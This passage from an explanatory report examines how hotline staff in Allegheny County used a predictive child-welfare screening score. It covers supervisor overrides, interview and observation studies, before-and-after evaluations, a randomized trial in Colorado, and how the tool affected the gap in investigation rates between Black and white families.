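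Staff can also agree with the correct score and still be wrong about a family. The correct score is only what the model would have predicted from accurate records, and most families with high scores do not have a child removed. A decision to open services is better evidence because investigators make it without the score, but they may rely on much of the same family history. They also make this decision only for families whom staff chose to investigate.

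In most overrides, supervisors disagreed with an alert that the model would also have produced from accurate data. If staff closed 34 percent of the 932 referrals with an alert, they made about 317 overrides. If they closed 43 percent of the 41 with a mistaken alert, only about 18 of those overrides were against alerts that should not have appeared, which leaves about 300 that were not. Some of these 300 decisions may have been mistakes. In 2019, Allegheny County DHS said it would examine why staff had screened out some high-scoring children aged four to six who were later reported again and investigated. But a second report does not prove that the first decision was wrong, since the family's situation may have changed.

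### How much control do overrides give staff?

The county has presented overrides as both a safeguard and a problem. The same 2019 summary attributes the lack of adverse effects partly to "workers' willingness to use their own discretion" and lists low agreement with the tool as a challenge to overcome. In 2024, the county planned to tell screeners which kinds of override improve or weaken the tool's performance. This feedback could help them learn from their mistakes, which they rarely had a chance to do before, but it could also discourage sound overrides if the county judged screeners mainly by whether they agreed with the tool.

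Overrides may give staff real control over decisions, since supervisors rejected a third or more of the alerts and their decisions followed the screeners' ratings more closely than the score. Staff may instead control only the exceptions to a default that other people set. The sharp fall in closed reports at a score of 18 and the 41 mistaken alerts support this second reading.

The missing alerts help decide between them. If the alert had been the main influence on staff, they would have investigated fewer of the families whose alert failed to appear. But they investigated families who should have had an alert at about the same rate whether or not it appeared. This comparison could be misleading if the families with missing alerts were more worrying in other ways, as their higher rate of acceptance for services suggests.

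A simple calculation also shows that something besides the alert contributed to the rise in investigations. Among families who should have had an alert, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after the launch, but only 31 percent of these families actually got one. If the alert alone had caused the increase, the investigation rate for that 31 percent would have had to rise by about 42 percentage points, to nearly 100 percent. It was about 66 percent. The researchers suggest that the scores staff saw, which were usually still fairly high, gave them new information, and that the tool's introduction may have led them to pay more attention to family history in general.

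The fall at 18 is also weaker evidence than it first appears. A cutoff like this is most informative when families just above and just below it are nearly identical. The researchers decided not to rely on that assumption because the model's inputs change in steps, so a family just above 18 may differ in an important way from one just below.

Under Version 1, the evidence suggests that staff had real control over individual decisions and that the alert was only one influence among several. If the county had automatically investigated every referral that should have had an alert, it would have opened six to eight more investigations per 100 referrals in the study. The rise in investigations of these families after the launch was smaller, at about three per 100 referrals in the study. Even if the default caused the whole rise, supervisors' freedom to close reports affected about twice as many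 families.

Supervisors can close a report with a score of 18, but they cannot move the cutoff to 19 or change which child's score counts for the household.

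## How do screeners use the score when they decide?

Records of past decisions show that hotline staff considered the score but did not always follow it. The records don't show how a screener weighed a particular score against what a teacher had just said on the phone. To find out, researchers questioned hotline staff in Allegheny County around the time of the tool's launch, watched staff at work there about five years later, and studied recordings of meetings in a Colorado county with a similar tool.

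### The first months

The county hired Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, to study how it introduced the tool. The firm interviewed 23 administrators, supervisors and screeners in July 2016, and surveyed screeners in September 2016 and again in early 2017. Allegheny County DHS published the results in January 2018.

Before the launch, some screeners looked families up in the Data Warehouse for nearly every report, and others did so for fewer than half. A search usually took 10 to 15 minutes, but a family with a long history could take an hour or more. The score gave every screener the same summary of these records, but they still differed in how often they used it:

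| How often the score informed a recommendation | September 2016 | Early 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Always or almost always | 7 of 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Sometimes | 4 of 16 | 6 of 18 |
| Never or almost never | 5 of 16 | 5 of 18 |

In early 2017, 39 percent of screeners said they used the score always or almost always. The question excluded referrals with a "mandatory screen-in" alert. Three of the screeners who did not use the score said they had already made up their minds before running it. Many others liked it because it confirmed their decision. Hornby Zeller suggested that the county might aim to have 85 percent of screeners using the score always or almost always by March 2018.

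All 18 screeners had seen a score that seemed wrong for the family's history, and only half trusted the tool to assess risk accurately. The software fault was still producing wrong scores at the time, although most screeners said they noticed them only occasionally.

Eleven of the 18 screeners rarely or never went back to the records to find the reason for a high score, mostly because they had already searched them. One said that the score stood for what a search would find. If many screeners came to think so, they would read less of the files and rely on the score instead. Reading the files probably helped them make up for the fault.

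### Explaining a family's history

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study of daily work with the tool. The researchers visited the hotline twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. During the visits, the screeners took 32 calls and made seven recommendations using the score, and two supervisors made 14 decisions. Hotline staff make more than 80 decisions a day, according to Allegheny County DHS, so the researchers saw about a quarter of one day's decisions.

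Screeners asked what had caused the events that the model counts in a family's records. Repeated reports about a child raise the score, for instance, but screeners sometimes concluded from the phone calls that separated parents were reporting each other in retaliation. In another case, a screener judged that a parent's criminal record no longer mattered because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years.

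In the teacher's case, suppose most of the earlier reports about the fourteen-year-old came from his father during a custody dispute. A screener who knew this might decide that the boy's score of 18 reflected the dispute rather than a danger to either child.

Such knowledge led staff to disagree with both high and low scores. They overrode one high score that seemed to come mainly from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They investigated one low-scoring report because the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting the family, and the model had no information about the visit.

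These accounts support the explanation in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff could compensate for wrong scores because they had other information. But they do not show that the staff's explanations were right, because Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the families afterwards, and a screener can find a harmless explanation for almost any long history.

Some staff also disagreed with the purpose of the score. They saw their job as judging whether a child was safe now, and did not think the chance of removal within two years should decide whether to investigate. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but did not know how to weigh it against the allegation. One screener objected that the agency's involvement makes a removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child.

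### Guessing what the model counts

The three-hour training before the launch used real referrals with the names removed. Trainers discussed each decision with staff, then revealed the score and asked whether it would have changed the decision. They also warned about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly the evidence that supports an existing opinion.

Afterwards, a member of the county's quality and analytics teams told Hornby Zeller that trainers needed to keep repeating that the score was not about the current allegation, because people forgot. Another pointed out that hotline staff used "risk" to mean an imminent risk of serious harm, while in the tool it meant the risk of a future report or placement.

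In the early 2017 survey, 17 of 18 screeners said they understood what the score predicted, and 16 said they understood the data behind it. But Kawakami and colleagues found that most staff knew very little about which facts the model used or how much each one counted. Some of them had joined after the survey. Staff who remembered any training said it covered little more than how to run and view the score. The county had published detailed reports on the model but deliberately told its own staff little, because it worried they might manipulate their entries to get the score they wanted.

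Staff tried to work out for themselves what affected the score. They bet on what a score would be before running it, and they ran it first without a particular family member and then with that person included. Many of their conclusions were right, including that a long history of reports tends to raise the score, but others were wrong. One screener told the researchers that allegations made no difference, then added neglect and caregiver substance abuse to a case that had begun with truancy and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the entries.

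These beliefs affected decisions. A screener who thinks a 17 reflects only the number of past reports will give it little weight, which is a mistake if the score reflects something else. Secrecy also did not fully prevent the behavior that worried the county. One participant avoided entering too many allegations when they might raise the score unfairly. Since Version 2 includes the allegation categories, a screener's opinion of the case can affect the score before the screener sees it.

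### Pressure from both sides

Several screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgment. They knew that the county's analysts discussed how often staff had overridden the high-risk default at monthly meetings. Nobody knew whether there was an acceptable override rate, but some believed they had exceeded it in certain months. One supervisor described helping screeners decide whether to accept a high-risk recommendation because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

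Staff had also lost interest in reporting scores that seemed wrong, and several had stopped, because they rarely received a useful answer. Some answers only explained why the score was right. Staff thought they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

Investigators pushed in the other direction. Some complained to a supervisor about having to investigate reports that the supervisor had opened only because of the high-risk label. The supervisor could not easily explain these decisions to them because investigators do not see the score. During the observations, the same supervisor closed a report with a score of 13, partly to spare the investigators work.

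In its 2024 review, Allegheny County DHS responded to the study by accepting that staff understood little about how the tool calculated scores. It also acknowledged that some felt pressure to follow the tool and thought the county discounted their feedback. Besides advice on overrides, it planned to train new staff on the science behind the tool through a new module and to make the display clearer, possibly with separate scores for several outcomes. It also cited the study as evidence that staff used the tool with caution, and argued that their reluctance should be weighed against research on errors in human judgment.

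This response treats the problem mainly as a misunderstanding. Better training could correct the belief that allegations do not count, but it would not settle whether a two-year prediction should influence a decision about a child's safety today. The county also plans to advise screeners on overrides, though screeners had complained that nobody acted on their own advice. The review does not give the override rate, if any, that the county considers too high.

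Staff turnover may increase the score's influence. Cheng and Chouldechova found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. At least four of the nine screeners in the 2022 study had never worked without it.

A score's influence on screeners can also fade. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, screening teams could see a score like Allegheny's only in the morning. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, mostly in the early months, and had no such effect on higher-risk ones.

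### Recorded meetings in Colorado

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed and analyzed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 referrals. The recordings captured what caseworkers said to one another as they decided, whereas interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The county had introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomized trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

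The tool came from the same research center as Allegheny's and also ranks the risk of removal within two years from 1 to 20, but the two counties use their scores differently:

| | Allegheny County | Douglas County during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A supervisor, on a screener's recommendation | A team of caseworkers, by consensus |
| What comes before the score | The screener's own risk and safety ratings | A group discussion and first assessment |
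| What staff see | A number, or a label that replaces it | A number and a chart of placement rates |
| Default decision | Yes, for some high and low scores | None |
| Current allegation in the model | Yes, since Version 2 | No |
| Criminal-justice records in the model | Yes | No |

Caseworkers never questioned a score that agreed with their team's view. They noted the agreement and moved on. Scores in the middle frustrated them. One team that was unsure whether to investigate looked up the score, found an 8, and was still unsure. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number."

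The chart could have helped, since it showed the share of children at each score who later entered foster care. A team could have agreed to investigate whenever that share exceeded, say, 10 percent. But the caseworkers discussed only the score. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers may have overlooked the chart, or that the placement rates in the middle of the scale were too similar to be useful.

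Allegheny's staff had the same difficulty. They generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14, which they called "yellow reports," and wanted the tool to show what had produced the score.

When the Colorado teams disagreed with a score, they usually explained it away. They said it gave too much weight to old events or to a factor such as alcohol, or that it missed something they knew. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems. Some of these objections were sound, since the model had no information about the current report. But the teams raised the tool's limitations only when they disagreed with it, so they did not test the score and their own judgment equally.

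Only two decisions changed because of a high score, and in both cases the team had first decided to close the report. One involved possible physical abuse with important facts missing, and the team took the uncertainty more seriously after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a child already had an open referral, and after seeing a score of 20 the team alerted the colleagues handling it and proposed a single investigation. Only some of the 207 referrals went to teams that could see the score, so the share of decisions that changed among those teams was higher than two in 207.

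Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions. This is weak evidence that the score had no influence, because with so few referrals the margin of error is wide. A family scoring ten points higher than another could have had odds of investigation anywhere from about 60 percent lower to 80 percent higher. An association would not have proved influence either, because staff and the model both use family history, which could affect both the score and the decision even if staff ignored the score.

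Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who wrote the study with a fourth researcher, also analyzed the whole Douglas County trial. According to Allegheny County DHS's summary of their 2023 working paper, they found that staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources, and that the tool shortened processing by about 5 percent per referral. Eiermann and colleagues say the later version of the paper reports that access to scores made staff slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, but no less likely to close low-risk ones.

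The Colorado studies are good evidence about what people do with a score they can freely ignore, since a team there could dismiss a 19 just by agreeing to. They are weaker evidence about Allegheny County, where a supervisor has to write a justification for closing a report with a high-risk label.

### Own rating first, score second

In early 2017, Allegheny's software locked the screener's own risk and safety ratings once the score appeared. One screener asked the county to remove the lock so that staff could adjust their ratings after seeing the score. The lock was useful because it kept a record of what the screener thought beforehand.

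Suppose the screener on the teacher's call rates both the risk and the threat as low, then sees a high-risk label because of the brother's score of 18. The ratings stay the same, but the label can still influence the recommendation, which the screener has not yet made. The supervisor makes the final decision and, unlike the screener, never has to form an opinion before seeing the score or label, because the case report presents it alongside the ratings and the recommendation.

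Other counties use a different order. The teams in *Better Together?* heard the full account of the call, then looked at the score, then discussed the case. The Douglas County teams discussed the case before they saw the score. This may be one reason why they changed so few decisions, since by then they had to reverse opinions they had already defended to their colleagues, rather than use the score to form them. However, none of these studies compared the two orders with the same staff and tool.

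The high-risk label also limits what Allegheny's staff can learn from the score, because it usually hides the very high numbers, the ones they pay most attention to. They still see a number for every household that scores between 13 and 17, including some of the scores they find hardest to use. At the top of the scale, the county mostly gives staff a default to investigate instead of a number showing how high the risk is.

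### When the score changes a decision

Staff are most likely to use the score when they are unsure and the score is clearly high or low. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners in the 2022 study said they used it when they were uncertain or, in one case, short of time. One screener found it useful for reports of a dirty house, where personal values might distort the judgment. The first of Colorado's two changed decisions also fits this pattern. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found that in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a risk score during investigations, the score led mainly to more services and foster-care placements for the highest-risk children.

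When staff have already made up their minds, a score that agrees with them usually doesn't affect the decision, and a middling score rarely does. In Allegheny County, a high score can change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion. A supervisor who sees no danger may open an investigation to avoid questions about overriding the score. The tool then causes the investigation, even though the supervisor learned nothing useful from the score.

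Staff may not know how much the score affects them. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation. But while the researchers were watching, the same screener saw a high score and switched from closing a report to investigating it, even though the score was too low to trigger the default. Other people may exaggerate the tool's influence, for example by blaming it for an unpopular decision.

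Observers can see the score change a recommendation, but seven recommendations are far too few to show how often that happens. If the score changed three in every 100, researchers watching seven would have only about a one in five chance of seeing even one change. The county could measure the rate directly by having screeners record a provisional recommendation, along with their ratings, before they run the score.

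## Did the tool change which families were investigated?

There is no record of what screeners would have recommended before they saw the score, so researchers have to infer the tool's effect by comparing groups of families. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince did this for the county in 2019 for Version 1 and in 2023 for its successor, each time comparing families reported before the launch with families reported after it. They said it was not feasible to randomly withhold the score from some referrals, so they had no group of similar families whose screeners were working without it at the same time.

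### The investigation rate around the launch

The 2019 evaluation covers only GPS referrals. It compares about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. The evaluators left out the tool's first four months because the county's original rule allowed a score only if the software matched at least one child on the referral to earlier county records. Newborns often have no such records, even when their parents have long ones. From December 2016, a match for anyone on the referral was enough.

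A comparison of two averages can mislead if the rate was already rising or falling. Interrupted time series analysis deals with this by fitting one line to the monthly figures before a change and another to those after it. In simplified form,

monthly rate = a + bt + cD + dDs,

where t counts the months from the start of the data, D is 0 before the launch and 1 after it, and s counts the months since the launch. The earlier trend is b, the sudden jump at the launch is c, and the change in the trend is d. The earlier line, extended past the launch, stands in for what would have happened without the tool. That is believable only if nothing else that matters changed abruptly at about the same time.

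The two methods give opposite results for the number of investigations. Staff investigated 48.2 percent of the children before the launch and 46.2 percent after it. When the evaluators adjusted for differences between the families, the rate was 3.1 percentage points lower after the launch, with a margin of error from 6.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher. But the rate had been falling by 0.45 points a month before the launch, and it was flat afterwards. If the earlier decline had continued for another eighteen months, the rate would have fallen a further eight points. By that reasoning, staff investigated more families than they would have without the tool.

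Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince give both results and suggest that the rate might well have kept falling without the tool. This is possible, but the decline was fairly short. It began only after the 2015 law on mandated reporting and might have leveled off anyway once staff had adjusted to the extra calls. The safest conclusion is that the tool had no large effect on the total number of investigations.

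### Did more investigations lead to action?

The tool's main purpose was to improve the choice of which families to investigate. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. Further action meant opening or reopening a case for services, or connecting the referral to one already open. They counted closing a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days.

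| Share of children | Before | After | Adjusted difference (points) | Jump at launch in the time series (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 48.2% | 46.2% | −3.1 | +2.2 |
| Accurate, among those investigated | 42.9% | 46.6% | +2.9 | +10.2 |
| Accurate, among those screened out | 85.0% | 84.3% | −1.2 | −2.5 |

Only the two improvements in the accuracy of investigations are clearly larger than chance would produce. The adjusted difference of 2.9 points means that staff accurately investigated about 24 more children a month, out of roughly 820 investigated. The decline in the accuracy of closed reports, if it is real, amounts to about 11 children a month.

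After the initial jump of ten points, the share of accurate investigations fell by 0.47 points a month, compared with 0.19 before the launch. Within fifteen months it had lost about seven of the ten points, though about three of those would be expected from the earlier trend. The faster decline could be due to chance, so it is uncertain how much of the loss had to do with the tool.

The evaluators used a loose measure of accuracy. A referral connected to an open case counts as accurate even though the agency already knew the family, and an investigation that found nothing to act on counts as accurate if the family is reported again. The agency also decides whether to take further action, so a change in how readily investigators opened cases would look like a change in screening.

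The evaluation also describes Version 1 as staff experienced it, which differed from its design. For at least thirteen of the eighteen months after December 2016, the software fault suppressed about two thirds of the alerts that should have appeared. A version without the fault might have had a larger effect.

### Eleven screeners and everyone else

Consistency did not change significantly among the eleven screeners, each of whom handled at least 350 referrals in each period. The spread of their investigation rates (the standard deviation) went from 4.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Seven screeners investigated more than before and four investigated less, with changes ranging from a 6-point decrease to a 7.5-point increase.

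A comparison in the same evaluation shows a much bigger divergence, though Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince include it mainly to check how typical the eleven were:

| Share of children investigated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals handled by the eleven screeners | 48.2% | 52.7% |
| Referrals handled by everyone else | 48.3% | 36.1% |

Before the launch, the two groups investigated at the same rate. Afterwards they were almost 17 percentage points apart, while the overall rate moved by only two. The second group's membership changed over this period, with some people leaving before the launch and others arriving after it. Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers were more likely to screen referrals in, which fits this pattern. The figures aren't adjusted for the kinds of calls each group took, and newer staff may have handled less serious ones. But even if only part of the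 gap reflects the screeners themselves, which screener took a call may have mattered more than the average effect of introducing the tool.

### Many changed decisions, almost the same rate

The stable rate is also compatible with the tool having redirected many investigations. The developers' figures from before the launch give an idea of how many. They imply that the high-risk default could have added at most six investigations per 100 referrals. They also give a limit for low scores, because 20 percent of referrals would have been in the low group and staff had investigated 24 percent of these:

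- 24 percent × 25 percent = 6 investigations that the high-risk default could add;
- 20 percent × 24 percent = 4.8 investigations that low scores could remove.

If staff had followed the score in all these cases, the investigation rate would have risen by about one percentage point. But the decision would have changed for 11 families in every 100, with an investigation added for six and dropped for five.

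Both numbers are upper limits because they assume that staff always follow the score. Supervisors closed a third or more of the referrals that had an alert. Version 1 had no default for low scores, so the five investigations would disappear only if screeners treated a low score as decisive. The calculation also assumes that staff would have gone on treating these families as they had before, and the historical rates include some CPS referrals. With the GPS figures for the later model, the limits are about 11 investigations added and four removed.

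The sizes of the groups matter less. Just before the launch, 22.6 percent of the children were in the top group and 18.4 percent were in the low group, according to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. With those shares, the limits are still about six and four.

The estimate also assumes that nothing changes for the medium and high groups, which make up more than half of all referrals. Staff saw scores for these families too, and an unsure screener may have investigated because of a 16 or closed the report because of an 11. The limit of eleven in 100 therefore applies only to scores at the two ends, and the tool as a whole could have changed more decisions than that. The rise that De-Arteaga and colleagues found among families who should have had an alert, about three per 100 referrals, is half of the six that the default could have added.

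### The second evaluation

The 2019 evaluation did not report decisions separately for each risk group, so it could not detect such an exchange, but the 2023 evaluation could. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the same 31,000 or so children from before the launch with about 20,000 reported from October 27, 2019, the day after the county widened its low-risk rule. This left out Version 1. New cases entered the comparison until early October 2020, which left almost six months of records for tracking what happened to each child.

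They also counted differently, treating all referrals about a family within 14 days of one another as a single episode, because several calls about one family often come close together. However, more than 95 percent of episodes contained just one referral.

The evaluators used a regression, instead of fitting trends, to estimate each child's chance of investigation. The regression accounted for the child's age, race, sex, risk group and history of reports, the month, and whether the referral concerned truancy or a family with an open case. They used it to predict every child's chance twice, once as if the report had come in before the tool was introduced and once as if it had come in after, and then compared the averages.

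The average chance of investigation after a GPS referral rose by 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 3.8 percent, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*. Staff became less likely to investigate lower-risk children and substantially more likely to investigate higher-risk ones. The high-risk protocol group accounted for the vast majority of the overall rise.

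The high-risk group contained about a quarter of the children in the later period. By a rough calculation, its investigation rate would have had to rise by about 8 points to raise the overall rate by 2 if no other group's rate had changed. If, for every 100 children overall, staff also investigated two fewer with lower scores, they would have had to investigate four more in the high-risk group, a rise of about 16 points in that group's rate. Six children in 100 would then have had a different outcome, three times the net increase of two.

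This is the best evidence from Allegheny County that investigations moved toward families with high scores under the later tool. But the default to investigate applied to those same families, so the evidence doesn't show that the model's predictions caused the move.

### Fewer cases opened, with or without the tool

The chance that an investigated GPS referral led to an open case fell by 8 percentage points, or 20 percent in relative terms. Case openings after CPS referrals, where the score plays no part, also fell, by 18.4 percent. Allegheny County concluded that other changes in policy and practice were the likely cause, so the fall in GPS cases does not by itself show that the tool was sending investigators to families who did not need services.

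That conclusion is reasonable, but it also weakens the 2019 result. The first evaluation took a rise in action after investigations as a sign of better screening, but it had no CPS comparison. If something other than the tool could reduce case openings by a fifth in the later period, something other than the tool could also have increased them in 2016.

The evaluators also followed the children for 180 days. The table gives the changes in percentage points between the two periods:

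| Within 180 days | After a GPS investigation | After a closed GPS report | After a CPS referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another report | −1.2 | −1.4 | No significant fall |
| Another report that staff investigated | +3.8 | −2.8 | Nearly the same rise as after a GPS investigation |
| Another investigation that led to services | +2.8 | −2.7 | No significant change |
| Removal from home | −2.7 | Too rare to analyze fully | −1.5 |

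After staff began using the tool, children whose reports they closed were less likely to be investigated over the next six months, and children they investigated were more likely to be investigated again. This is limited evidence that staff became better at sorting families, because they also used the tool for the second decision. A family that scores 19 in March will probably have a similar score in June, with the same default to investigate, and a low-scoring family will tend to score low again. Some agreement between the two decisions would therefore appear even if the score had nothing to do with danger to the child. The new investigations that led to services are better evidence, because investigators do not see the score, although they can see the same family history.

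Better targeting alone doesn't easily explain the fall in removals either. If staff were investigating riskier families, more of those families should have lost a child to foster care, unless the investigations or services prevented it. Allegheny County attributes the fall to better screening decisions and describes the fall among CPS referrals as smaller and not statistically significant. That second claim relies on raw averages. In the adjusted results, removals after CPS referrals fell by 1.5 points, more than half the fall among investigated GPS referrals. The difference between the two falls is about 1.2 points.

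### What else changed at the same time

In August 2016 the county introduced a model, a display, a default, a new role for screeners and new rules on field screens, which are home visits. The county had required a field screen when a child under seven was present, and the new rules lowered that age to four. They also required one for children who were homeschooled or attended an online school, and for families with at least four referrals in two years and no investigation.

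The results by age suggest that these rules had effects of their own. At the launch, accuracy for closed reports about children aged four to six fell by 4.7 points, the only statistically significant drop in any age group. Staff no longer had to visit these children before closing a report. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suggest that the visits had helped staff find children who needed an investigation, and that staff may sometimes have opened an investigation in place of the missing visit. Dropping the visits could have had either effect even without a predictive model.

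By late 2019 the tool's effect was harder to isolate. The county had replaced the model, widened the low-risk rule and dropped the field-screen requirement for families with four referrals. More than three years had passed since the comparison period, and staff had gained experience using a score. Adjusting for families' characteristics cannot remove the effect of a new rule that applies to everyone.

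The pandemic then closed schools, disrupted services and kept families at home. The evaluators sensibly added a separate term for referrals from March 15, 2020 onward and let it vary by month. As a result, the estimate of the overall change depends mainly on just the four and a half months of the later period that came before the pandemic. The pattern across risk groups also reflects the pandemic months, when different kinds of people may have been calling the hotline.

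CPS referrals help evaluators identify changes that affected the whole agency, such as the drop in case openings, but evaluators cannot use them to separate the effects of the tool's parts. If the county had introduced the default six months after the score, or changed the field-screen rules on a different date, evaluators could have compared the stages. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the policies around it, and describe their results as the combined effect.

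### A randomized trial in Colorado

A large Colorado county other than Douglas County did withhold scores at random. In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report on 4,681 children whose families were referred to the agency between November 2020 and March 2022. A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when it was first referred. The team deciding on the referral could look up the children's scores for one group, while the same software showed no scores for the other. A household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again.

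Chance alone determined which families had a visible score, so new policies and the pandemic affected families with and without one equally. Any later difference beyond chance is due to the score. Teams did not have to use the score, but their notes show they looked it up in at least 73 percent of the decisions for which it was available.

The teams investigated about 30 percent of families whether or not they could see the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. In both groups, the chance of an investigation was almost the same at every score. Grimon and Mills point out that the caller's current concern often determines whether the team investigates, and that the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.

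Yet the teams seem to have chosen different children to investigate when they had scores. Random assignment made the two groups of children equally likely to come to harm at the start, so if the children who weren't investigated did better in one group, the teams had probably chosen better in that group. Among children whose reports the teams closed without investigating, those in the group with scores later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, though the difference was small (0.06 standard deviations) and only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6 percent in the other group.

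The first of these tests has a weakness, because teams sometimes sent a family visitor, offered voluntary services or involved the police after closing a report. Grimon and Mills note this elsewhere, but their argument that only the choice of children can explain the difference depends on the agency having done nothing for the children whose reports it closed. They found no change in the overall level of these services, though the teams may have directed them to different families. The finding about injuries supports their explanation, because it concerns injuries that the children had before the investigator arrived.

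Across all the children, hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The margin of error ranges from a fall of about 43 percent to a slight rise, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 if there were no real effect. An index combining injuries with five other kinds of visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers chose the six components in advance, but not the method of combining them. They found no detectable effect on removals or new reports.

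The reduction in injuries is large for a tool that left the number of investigations unchanged. For every 100 children, the teams investigated 30 and prevented about 3.4 injury visits. Even if the score had sent every one of those investigations to a different child, each would have had to prevent, on average, about 0.11 more visits than the one it replaced, or two thirds of the average child's total. This is possible if the score helped teams find a few children in extreme danger. The drop in the share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index, from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, gives some support to that, although this comparison was not planned in advance. The true effect on injuries may well be smaller than 21 percent.

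The teams' notes suggest how a score could help even if no one follows it. When teams could see a score, they mentioned siblings or custody more often and used more words about timing, such as "prior" and "immediate". The reduction in harm came almost entirely from referrals where the teams had noted some uncertainty. Seeing a summary of the family's past may have freed the teams to think about what had changed.

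Comparing risk groups can miss part of a tool's effect. In Colorado, the teams exchanged one family for another at similar scores, so an evaluator looking for a shift in investigations from low to high scores would have found almost none. The same kind of exchange may have happened in Allegheny County, in addition to the shift toward high scores.

### Would the same hold in a county with defaults?

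The trial is strong evidence that a score can redirect investigations in one county, but that Colorado county used its score very differently from Allegheny County. About five workers discussed each referral and had to agree, while in Allegheny County one supervisor decides. The Colorado model did not use the current allegation, so the workers knew they had to judge the allegation themselves. Most importantly, no score triggered a default, so the teams could close a report about a child who scored 20 as easily as one about a child who scored 2.

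Grimon and Mills used the trial's data to ask whether a rule like Allegheny County's would have added anything. They looked at children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams had closed. These children later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when the teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 more when they could. Such a rule would have caught some children in danger when workers had no score, but workers who could see it had already found most of them. Grimon and Mills conclude that forcing more investigations would have helped little, especially given what those investigations cost. They inferred this from a small number of children and did not test such a rule directly.

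Evidence on defaults suggests the opposite. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares children just above the score at which an investigation becomes the default with children just below it. Those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the referral, but their parents were more likely to go to jail. Grimon and Mills cite an earlier version when discussing Pittsburgh's mandatory screen-in rule.

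The two findings can both be true. Colorado's teams had already used the score to reconsider families they would have left alone, while a default can send an investigator to a family even when nobody has changed their mind. The comparison at the threshold depends on the two groups being otherwise alike, which De-Arteaga and colleagues were unwilling to assume for Version 1. If the groups are alike, the default changes which families staff investigate, and this makes some children safer. The estimate applies to households close to the cutoff, such as the teacher's, where the brother scored exactly 18. It is a much poorer guide to how an investigation would affect a household that scored 20, or how the low-risk default affects one that scored 5.

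## Was it the tool or the staff that narrowed the gap between Black and white families?

Hotline staff in Allegheny County investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about white children, both before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016. Two groups of researchers disagree about what narrowed this gap. Cheng and colleagues credit the staff, whose decisions were less unequal than the tool's would have been. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool, because staff decisions became less unequal after the county introduced it.

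The gap is the investigation rate for Black children or families minus the rate for white ones, in percentage points. A gap does not prove unfair treatment, since one group may face greater danger or need more help. But it matters to many families. According to Cheng and colleagues, more than half of Black children in the United States go through a child-protection investigation, twice the proportion of white children.

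### One set of families, three gaps

In a hypothetical group of 100 Black and 100 white reported families, 40 Black and 25 white families have high scores. Without the tool, staff investigate 28 of the 40 high-scoring Black families (70 percent) and 13 of the 25 high-scoring white families (52 percent). They also investigate 24 Black and 27 white families with lower scores.

If the tool alone decided, the county would investigate every high-scoring family and no others. Suppose instead that staff decide, but they see the scores and the default is to investigate high-scoring families. Suppose they then investigate 80 percent of high-scoring families of each race and treat the others as before.

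| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| The tool alone | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Staff with the tool | 56 | 47 | 9 |

The gap is 15 points with the tool alone, 12 with staff alone, and 9 with both. Adding staff to the tool therefore narrows the gap by six points, while adding the tool to staff narrows it by three. One comparison could also show a narrower gap while the other shows a wider one. If the gap with both had been 13, staff would still have narrowed the tool's gap, but the tool would have widened the staff's.

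The example also shows how a tool can reduce the gap in staff decisions even if its own gap is the widest. The tool's gap exists only because more Black families have high scores. Part of the staff's gap exists because staff treat families with similar scores differently, and the default removes that difference among families with high scores.

### The tool alone against staff with the tool

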